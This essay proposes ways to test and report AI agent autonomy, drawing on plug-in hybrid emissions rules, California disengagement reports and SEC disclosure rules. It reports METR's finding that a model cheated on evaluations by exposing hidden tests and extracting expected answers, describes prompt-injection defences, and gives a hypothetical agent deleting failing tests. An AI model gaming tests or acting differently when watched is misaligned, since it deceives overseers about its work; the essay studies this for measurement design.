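A plug-in hybrid runs on electricity until its battery is empty and then mostly on its engine. The laboratory measures both modes, but it can't measure how often the owner will charge the car. Regulators therefore assume a share of kilometres driven on electricity, the utility factor, and calculate the official value from it:

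$$\text{official CO}_2 = u \times \text{CO}_2\text{ in battery mode} + (1 - u) \times \text{CO}_2\text{ in engine mode}$$

Here u is the utility factor. *Good on Paper*, by the blogger LeRaffl (2026), describes a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on its engine. Its official value is 40 grams if u is 75% and 120 grams if u is 25%. According to ICCT calculations reported by Auto Express, the rating of one BMW X1 plug-in hybrid rose from about 45 to 96 grams when regulators lowered the assumed share of battery driving for 2025, although the car hadn't changed.

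Owners charged much less than regulators had assumed. According to Díaz and Tietge's data from on-board meters, plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official value. An analysis led by Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, found a real electric share of only 25–31%, according to Particle.news' *Real-World Data Show Plug-In Hybrids Use About Four Times the Fuel Claimed*.

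Ariadne (2025), a German research project, found that the official fuel use of petrol plug-in hybrids fell from 1.7 litres per 100 km for cars registered in 2021 to 1.25 for those registered in 2023, while real use rose slightly to a little over 6 litres. Bigger batteries probably explain part of the official drop, because the formula assumes that people drive more on electricity when their car has a longer electric range.

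Regulators planned to correct the assumption in two steps. The formula includes a distance, and increasing that distance lowers the electric share calculated for the same battery. Öko-Institut (2025), an environmental research institute, estimated the gap in fuel consumption that remains under each version of the formula.

| Version of the formula | Distance in the formula | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
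| Until 2024 | 800 km | Over 300% |
| 2025–2026 | 2,200 km | About 100% |
| Planned from 2027 | 4,260 km | About 40% |
| Fitted to real driving | 7,200 km | About 20% |

On November 28, 2026, a day before the second step was due to begin, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. After 2030, regulators would regularly update the assumed share from road data. Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the German carmakers' association welcomed the delay and that the campaign group Transport & Environment opposed it. Carmakers had a lot to gain, since the fine for exceeding a fleet's CO2 target is €95 per gram for every car registered, according to LeRaffl. In early December the postponement was still a proposal.

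An agent test that combined attended and unattended work into one result would need a similar assumption. Suppose a task takes 3 minutes of a person's time when the agent runs unattended and 15 minutes when the person supervises it. If the vendor assumes that 80% of tasks run unattended, the average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4 minutes. If customers run only 30% unattended, the average is 11.4 minutes, more than twice the advertised time. The test should therefore report the 3 and the 15 separately, so that buyers can calculate the average using the unattended share from their own logs.

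Correcting the share might not be enough. According to the same Particle.news summary, plug-in hybrids used about 3 litres of fuel per 100 km even in their mainly electric mode. Similarly, an "unattended" mode may still send some questions to a person, so testers should measure how much help it needs instead of assuming it needs none.

### A driving cycle for agents

A test for agents has to fix four things.

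1. The tasks. Every product gets the same instructions, files and tools, and a checker inspects the result without relying on the agent's own report. The set should include small and large jobs in known proportions, so that readers can reweight the results to their own mix of work.
2. The settings. Testers install the product as a new customer would and leave its defaults alone. They then repeat the test in the most permissive mode and the most restrictive one, since customers use those too.
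3. The user. A script or a language model plays the person. For the login page redesign, it might hold a short list of facts, such as the brand colour and the need to keep the password-reset link, and reveal each one only when the agent asks. It approves actions that the job requires, refuses any others and always takes one minute to reply.
4. The count of help. The testers record each approval, answer, correction and takeover separately, because a click and a ten-minute repair are very different amounts of help.

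A language model's answers can vary between runs, so testers need to use the same model and instructions for every product. Agents vary too. By the sample-size rule for randomised offers, testers need about 1,600 runs per product to detect a five-point difference in completion rate between two products that each finish about half their tasks. They need more if the runs repeat a small set of tasks.

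### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user, human or AI, helps the agent only when it asks. The evaluation finds the least involvement with which the agent reaches a chosen success rate, T:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no user. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5, the highest level of autonomy.
2. If it falls short, the testers run the tasks again with a user who only approves or rejects actions, as at Level 4. In later rounds the user also gives advice, then collaborates, and finally leads the work.
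3. The testers stop when the agent reaches T, and use the log of what the user did to assign a level.

Suppose an agent completes 55% of the tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice. The agent is at Level 3 if the threshold T is 80%, Level 4 if T is 70% and Level 5 if T is 50%, so a published level can't be interpreted without T. Because T is a cutoff, two agents that complete 79% and 81% of the tasks alone could also end up a level apart when T is 80%.

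A product's default mode can also lower its level. An agent that waits for approval before editing a file will fail every editing task in the first round. That result is correct if the test is meant to rate the product as shipped. To find out what the model could do alone, testers would have to repeat the first round in a mode that doesn't wait for approval.

Testing an agent at Level 1 takes five rounds, which is expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect and then moving up or down. They only sketch this procedure and don't report a trial of it.

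### Completion with a limited number of interventions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They study defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Their software tracks which data the agent can trust and asks a person only about actions that might break a security rule. They count these interventions in two ways.

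The first measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of interventions on the tasks that the agent completed. Failed tasks don't count because an agent that is stuck tends to repeat blocked actions, and a real user would soon stop it. The second is the task completion rate with at most k interventions, or TCR@k:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with } k \text{ or fewer interventions}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

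TCR@0 resembles the hands-off rate, but only successful tasks count towards it. With no limit on k, the measure is the ordinary completion rate.

Suppose that products A and B each attempt the same ten tasks.

| Interventions needed | Tasks A completes | Tasks B completes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Task not completed | 4 | 1 |

Adding up the rows gives the completion rate for each limit.

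| Limit on interventions per task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% |
| No limit | 60% | 90% |

A is better for jobs that run overnight with nobody available, while B is better if someone can answer one question per task. The human-in-the-loop load is 3 for A and 12 for B, so B looks four times as demanding, but it also finishes three more tasks. An agent that completed nothing would have a load of zero, so the load is useful only alongside a completion rate.

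Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | When it involves a person | TCR@0 | Human-in-the-loop load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with rule checks | When an action fails a security check | 35.5% | 32.4 |
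| FIDES | The same, but untrusted text stays hidden from the planning model by default | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | The same, but the agent knows the rules and plans around them | 59.1% | About 17 |

The first two agents complete the same share of tasks when there is no limit on interventions. Their 11-point difference in TCR@0 comes only from the rule for when to ask. Earlier papers compared protected agents at TCR@0 with unprotected agents that had no limit on interventions, which overstated how much the protection reduced task completion.

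These numbers are a limited measure of autonomy. Kolluri and colleagues count actions that would have needed approval and assume a person would have agreed, so nobody had to read or judge a request. They also don't count corrections. The result depends heavily on the tasks. On WASP, a set of website tasks such as upvoting a post, Prudentia needed no interventions because it could do the tasks without reading any untrusted text.

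An agent can also reduce its approval count by making each request broader. Prudentia may ask the user to vouch for a whole email that contains ten chores, where another agent would ask for ten separate approvals. With the single request, the user accepts all ten chores before seeing how the agent will do them. Testers should record what each approval covered as well as how many there were.

### Vendors that prepare for the test

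Once buyers or regulators rely on a test, vendors have a reason to prepare for it. A vendor could train its model on the published tasks, submit a version with a larger computing budget than customers get, or add rules that pre-approve exactly the commands the test needs. The closest equivalent to Volkswagen's software would be a product that recognised the test's files and stopped showing permission prompts.

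Testers can use hidden tasks to detect whether a vendor has tuned its product to the test. They write one pool of tasks, publish half and keep the other half secret. Suppose a product completes 85% of 400 public tasks without help but only 60% of 400 hidden ones. The margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 6 points, so chance can't explain it. The 60% is the better estimate of how the product handles new work. Testers also need to replace hidden tasks they have used, because a vendor whose servers run the agent can read every task the agent receives.

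Testers can buy an ordinary subscription under an ordinary name so that the developer can't give them special settings. In Feng and colleagues' certification scheme, the developer instead privately supplies an agent for the certifying body to test, which gives the testers better access but lets the developer choose the version. A certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings changed, though small updates would go through a quicker procedure. If a product changes several times a week, the certifying body would need a rule for which updates matter, or it could rerun a random tenth of the tasks on each release.

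### Agents that cheat

The agent can also exploit the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the agent's runtime.

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

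| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. The spread is so large partly because of how METR estimates the horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. If the model seems to succeed at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long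 tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

A simple completion rate would change less. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks properly and without help, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its TCR@0 is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the testers discard those tasks and 70% if cheating counts as success. Cheating also reduces the need for help, since an agent that has found the answer has no reason to ask questions.

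Counting cheating as failure is the best default for an autonomy test, because a customer can't use a solution that works only on the test. In the auth.ts job, an agent could make the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. A checker that only reran the remaining tests would record an unaided success, while a checker with its own hidden copy of the tests, or a developer who read the change, would record a failure. Testers should still publish all three values, since a wide spread shows that the score depends on judgements about individual runs.

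METR believes prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Every product should therefore get the same written rules, for example that the agent must not change the tests. Testers can still count only the cheating they find. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, so an agent might behave better when it recognises a test.

The tester's independence also matters. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

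### Checking the test against real use

Only field data can show whether a test still resembles real use. After each round of testing, an auditor could compare a product's test score with the share of similar tasks that customers completed unaided. Suppose the test score rises from 70% in the first year to 85% in the second, while the field rate rises from 56% to 58%. The field rate has then fallen from 80% of the test score to 68%, and most of the improvement on the test has not reached customers.

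Díaz and colleagues recommend that the EU correct for this kind of drift by lowering a carmaker's future CO2 targets in proportion to the growth in its gap. For agents, the auditor could multiply each new score by the previous year's ratio. A ratio of 80% would lower the second-year score from 85% to 68%, which is still too high but closer to the true 58%. The correction also removes some of the reward for tuning, because a product that does well only on the test would have its score lowered more the next year.

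The car data also shows how a field audit can go wrong. Garages and manufacturers collect the meter readings, some of them only with the owner's consent, so the sample isn't random. It covers about 42% of the cars registered in 2021, excluding zero-emission cars, but only 13% of those registered in 2023. Díaz and colleagues weighted the sample to match the mix of cars sold, which lowered the 2023 gap for cars other than plug-in hybrids by about 3 points. An audit of agents has the same problem if only some customers share their logs, and the newest version will always have the least data.

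### What a test can't measure

A test can measure how much help an agent needs, but not how much people give it. Real users approve things they haven't read, interrupt out of impatience, leave questions unanswered overnight and switch modes as their trust changes. The scripted user does none of this, so the test score can't be used to predict a customer's hands-off rate, even if the test set matches the customer's work exactly.

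The simulated person also knows from the start what the finished login page should look like. Many real users decide what they want only after seeing the first version, and they then send more messages however well the agent performed. Testers could write scripts in which the user changes their mind, but they would have to assume how often this happens, just as they have to assume a utility factor.

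A fixed set of tasks also goes out of date, because it can't include the uses people later find for new features. It leaves out work that no checker can grade, such as a plan whose value becomes clear only months later. And because nobody depends on the output of a test, the results can't show whether customers would have kept the work.

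## Publishing a figure that others can compare

A vendor can fit the results of the earlier steps on one page and publish that page beside the headline figure. Two older reporting rules, one for self-driving cars and one for company accounts, are useful examples to follow.

### Miles per disengagement

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement happens when the autonomous mode switches off, either because the system detects a failure or because safety requires the test driver to take over at once. Companies also reported their autonomous miles, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement. According to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple about 118.

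The rule defined the event loosely. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) criticises the DMV for not defining "safe operation" or how quickly a takeover must happen to count as "immediate". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) found that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. It also cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision without the driver. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles and each have 100 takeovers. If one reports all 100 and the other reports only the 20 that prevented a collision, the first has 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second has 50,000.

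The rule also didn't control where the cars drove. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs or on freeways, where drivers usually take over less often. A DMV spokesman said the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another". Journalists ranked the companies anyway, though Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) had already warned against it.

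Companies' opinions of the disengagement rate also varied. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved in 2018, to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. A year later its rate had improved again, but Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Chris Urmson, then head of Aurora, argued that measuring companies this way pressures test drivers not to take over. An agent vendor whose sales depend on a hands-off rate has a similar reason to discourage users from stepping in.

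The California DMV opened new draft rules for comment in April 2025, and its revised text that December dropped the disengagement reports. In February 2026 it released reports covering more than 9 million test miles under the old system, and on April 28 it adopted the new rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV says the new data also covers hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled.

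The new event is narrower, but companies still have to judge whether a system was driving reliably, and they test on different roads. The equivalent change for agents would be to count corrections of the agent's mistakes separately from routine approvals. Vendors would also need to publish their default settings and mix of work, since these affect a hands-off rate as much as roads affect a disengagement rate.

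### Reconciling a company's own measure

In the United States, companies must prepare their accounts under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), but many also publish measures of their own, such as profit without certain costs. *Regulation G* (2003), issued by the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a listed company that publishes such a measure to also present the most directly comparable GAAP measure and a numerical reconciliation between the two.

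Related rules and the staff interpretations in the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) go further, and most have a natural equivalent for agents.

| Rule or staff view on company measures | Equivalent for an autonomy figure |
|---|---|
| Give the standard measure equal or greater prominence, including in headlines | Put the standard hands-off rate beside the vendor's own score |
| Don't give a measure a label that belongs to something else | Don't call a rate "hands-off" if it ignores some approvals |
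| Disclose and explain changes between periods, and recast old figures if the change is significant | Recompute earlier rates under the new rule |
| Don't remove one-off losses while keeping one-off gains | Don't leave out failed runs while keeping lucky ones |

If A's vendor wanted to advertise a "self-completion rate" of 71%, it would have to explain how it got from the standard hands-off rate of 62% to that figure.

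| Step | Sessions that qualify | Sessions in total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hands-off rate | 620 | 1,000 | 62% |
| Add sessions in which people approved only file edits | 670 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Leave out sessions in which people corrected their own instructions | 670 | 940 | 71% |

The table starts from the standard rate because SEC staff think starting with the company's own measure gives it too much prominence. A reader who thinks approvals of edits should count as human involvement can undo the step that excludes them and keep the other step.

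Reconciliation can't fix every misleading figure. SEC staff believe some measures would mislead investors even with extensive, detailed disclosure. Similarly, a "hands-off success rate" that included sessions in which the software refused every action would mislead readers no matter how it was footnoted.

Regulation G wouldn't apply to an autonomy figure, because it covers financial measures and excludes operating statistics such as subscriber numbers. The SEC's guidance in the Federal Register (2020) covers operating statistics such as daily active users when companies include them in management's discussion of results. The SEC generally expects companies to define the metric clearly and explain how they calculate it, why it is useful and how managers use it. A listed vendor that followed this guidance would explain its figure well, but investors still couldn't compare it with a rival's,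 because there is no equivalent of GAAP for agents. Someone has to define a standard measure first. The hands-off rate is a reasonable candidate if it counts only human messages and human decisions.

### A one-page form

The form has eleven fields. "Yes" means that the use in that column isn't safe without the field.

| Field | What the vendor writes | One product over time | Two products on one task type | Public headline |
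|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and unit | What it counted, per tool call, turn, session or user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denominator | All units counted, the dates, and anything left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clock | When timing starts, pauses and stops | Yes, for durations | Yes, for durations | Yes, for durations |
| Percentiles | The median and at least one high percentile | | | Yes, for durations |
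| Approval mode | The default, and the rate in each mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users and consent | Whose use it covers, and who could opt out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task types | The rate and number of units for each type | Yes | Yes | |
| Disposition | The share of work people kept, and the waiting period | | Yes | Yes |
| Versions | Product and model versions in use | Yes | Yes | |
| Known breaks | The date and likely effect of each change | Yes | | |
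| Test result | The score on a shared test, beside the field result | | Yes | |

A trend or comparison can use any percentile if it is the same one each time. A headline needs the median because readers will assume that the figure describes typical use. Disposition also matters in a headline, because most people who read that an agent worked alone will assume that it produced something useful. A headline that includes a word such as "doubled" must also report known breaks.

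The blank cells are still worth filling in if the vendor has the data. For example, disposition isn't essential for tracking how often people step in, but it helps explain why they began to step in less often.

### The form for A and B

The results for A and B come from the earlier examples, and the remaining entries are invented.

| Field | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Event and unit | Session with no human message or approval after the first instruction: 62% | Same definition: 47% |
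| Denominator | 1,000 sessions that people started in October 2026 | Same |
| Clock | From the first instruction to the final stop, including waits | Same |
| Percentiles, hands-off sessions | Median 3 minutes, 95th percentile 22 minutes | Median 8 minutes, 95th percentile 51 minutes |
| Approval mode | Default auto; 80% in auto, 8% in manual | Default manual; 84% in auto, 10% in manual |
| Users and consent | Individual accounts that allow data use | All company accounts |
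| Task types | Small 70% of 800, large 30% of 200 | Small 75% of 300, large 35% of 700 |
| Disposition | Hands-off work kept for 30 days: 27.9% of all sessions | 35.7% |
| Versions | 4.1 to 4.3, one model | 2.8, one model |
| Known breaks | Auto became the default on September 1 | None this year |
| Test result, same ten tasks | 5 finished without help, 6 in total | 3 finished without help, 9 in total |

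Either vendor, or a journalist, may then claim the following:

"In October 2026, the hands-off rate was 62% for A and 47% for B, but with an even mix of small and large tasks it would have been 50% for A and 55% for B. 28% of A's sessions and 36% of B's produced unattended work that people kept for 30 days. Because the products have different users and default modes, none of these figures shows which agent would need less help from the same person."

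The form doesn't support a claim about small tasks alone. B's 5-point lead on small tasks has a margin of error of about 6 points, and each product would need roughly 1,300 small-task sessions to reliably detect a gap of that size. The shared test doesn't reliably show a difference either, because the gap between 5 and 3 tasks out of ten could easily be chance. A's vendor also can't treat a rise since August as growing autonomy, because the default changed on September 1.

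### One number, a profile, or neither

People who want one common number can cite California as evidence that buyers and journalists will rank products whatever the vendors advise, so the ranking might as well use a shared definition. Pete Kelly, of the research firm LMC Automotive, made a similar argument about disengagements. He wanted policymakers to spell out when a test driver should take over.

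A single score needs weights, and the choice of weights can decide which product scores higher. If the score is an average of the hands-off rate, with weight w, and the kept rate, with weight 1 − w, then A scores 62w + 27.9(1 − w) and B scores 47w + 35.7(1 − w). A comes out ahead if w is above about 34%, and B if it is below. Nothing about agents makes 30% or 40% the correct weight. A single number for comparing products is easier to defend when it has a narrow meaning, such as the share of tasks completed without help on a fixed test.

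Others hold that agents can be compared only through a profile of several measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, cited in Anthropic's study of agents in practice, propose describing each agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Staufer and colleagues record 45 fields for each agent in their index. With a profile, a buyer who runs jobs overnight can weigh the same facts differently from a buyer who supervises every job. California's new rules also replace a well-known ratio with several measures.

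A weakness of profiles is that each vendor can advertise the row where it leads. From the form above, A would quote 62% and B would quote 35.7%. An equal-prominence rule like the SEC's would limit this by requiring vendors to show the standard hands-off rate beside whichever measure they chose. The rule wouldn't make anyone read all eleven fields, so the form has to mark the essential ones.

Anthropic considers it too early for regulators to mandate particular forms of human involvement, and would rather they focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. A rule based on approvals could lock in a style of oversight that experienced users tend to abandon, according to Anthropic's evidence. California's history supports some caution, since the state collected disengagement reports for roughly a decade (Waymo's report on 2018 was its fourth) before deciding that they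 weren't informative.

However, a reporting requirement would not force users to approve actions, so a vendor whose users never approve anything could complete the form without changing its product. The form could still influence behaviour, as Urmson feared with test drivers, if buyers or regulators treated a higher or lower figure as better. Publishing disposition beside the hands-off rate reduces that pressure, because discouraging people from stepping in would probably lower the share of work they keep. Regulators also need published figures to judge when the science is mature enough for firmer rules. Anthropic calls for better monitoring after release and for cross-industry work on linking requests into sessions.

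Trends within one product work well for a vendor trying to improve it, but buyers can't use them to choose between products. Tracking trends is the least ambitious option. A company can keep the same definitions and logs from month to month, and it doesn't need a rival's cooperation. Apple went from about 1 mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, while Waymo improved by only 20%. A ranking by improvement would put Apple far ahead, even though Waymo's cars drove about 112 times as far between disengagements in 2019.

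A single company's trend can also mislead. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, attacked Uber by publicising a fall in the figure for Nuro, Uber's partner in a planned robotaxi service, from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro also drove fewer miles in 2025. The ratio alone can't show whether Nuro's system got worse or its testing moved to harder roads. Companies also change what they measure. Anthropic charted turn lengths in February, but its June study reported shares of decisions, so the two don't form a trend.

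### Who could run a reporting scheme

No public scheme in 2026 appears to publish hands-off rates for competing agents under one definition, but parts of such a scheme exist. Staufer and colleagues' index covers what products permit. Jellyfish Research measures actual use, but only in Claude Code and without defining autonomy.

Tools for comparing adoption are further along. Young describes Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which since late 2025 has let a company compare its use of Copilot with that of similar organisations. Microsoft also sorts users into five tiers. A "power user" has used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks and averages at least 15 actions a week. Someone who asks for 15 short summaries a week could qualify, but handing over one two-day project a week would not be enough. The tiers measure how regularly and how often people use Copilot, so comparing autonomy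 would need different data.

A standards body could write the definitions. In real estate, the National Association of Real Estate Investment Trusts defined a profit measure called "funds from operations". SEC staff accept that definition, and companies may adjust the measure if they follow the rules on explaining adjustments. An industry group for agents could similarly define the hands-off rate, perhaps building on the shared logging format, and a regulator could adopt the definition later. The main risk is that vendors in the group would choose a definition that suits their products' defaults.

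Outside auditors could check that a vendor's numbers match its logs. An auditor could draw a random sample of sessions, recompute each field under the published definitions and report any differences, without publishing any transcripts. This would catch errors and hidden exclusions. Two vendors' audited figures could still differ because they have different users, and an auditor paid by the vendor has some reason to be lenient.

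Researchers could also pool transcripts from people who agree to share them, as SWE-chat does for open-source developers. They would apply one counting rule to every product's sessions, and anyone could check the result. Pooled data is especially useful for testing the form, for instance by measuring how often two people applying the same definition disagree about whether a session was hands-off.

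A pool contains less information than its number of sessions suggests, because sessions from the same person tend to be alike. The effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of sessions, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's sessions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that ρ is 0.2 and the hands-off rate is about 50%.

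| Pool of 1,000 sessions for one product | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 1 session each | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 200 people, 5 sessions each | 556 | 4 points |
| 40 people, 25 sessions each | 172 | 7 points |

Researchers should therefore recruit more people before collecting more sessions from each. Even a large pool would be weak evidence about either product's typical customer, because it would include only people who agreed to share their transcripts.

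### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The form contains only totals, but totals can still reveal individuals. Suppose A's vendor withholds one task type because it has only six sessions, and publishes the rest. If the published types add up to 994 sessions, 616 of them hands-off, a reader can subtract these from the totals of 1,000 and 620 and learn that four of the six were hands-off. To prevent this, the vendor would have to merge the small group with another or withhold a second group. Young's proposal for measuring adoption excludes individual scores and reports only on groups above a minimum size. The same rule would suit this form, although small vendors would have to leave more cells empty.

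Vendors may also regard some fields as trade secrets. A competitor could use the share of sessions in each mode and the mix of work to decide which customers to pursue. Percentages without session counts would reveal less, but readers couldn't calculate margins of error. A vendor could publish rounded counts and give exact ones to an auditor. California made a similar compromise in its 2026 rules, under which the DMV asks manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports their case for safety instead of submitting all of it. The DMV says the full evidence can be highly technical and voluminous.

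Much of the form takes little work to fill in once the logs exist, but checking labels takes time and running tests is expensive. If a person needs 15 minutes to check one session's task type and disposition, a sample of 400 takes 100 hours. If a run costs $5, a shared test with 1,600 runs in each of three approval modes costs $24,000 per product. Vendors would have to repeat the test as their products change. A small company could fill in the headline fields every quarter and join a shared test once a year.

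Participation may be a bigger problem than cost. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments. The index had no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields. Vendors with flattering figures would probably be the first to join a voluntary scheme, which would repeat the selection problem at the level of companies. Regulation G avoids this by applying only when a company chooses to publish its own measure. A rule for agents could likewise let vendors stay silent about autonomy but require any vendor that advertised a figure to publish the form with it.
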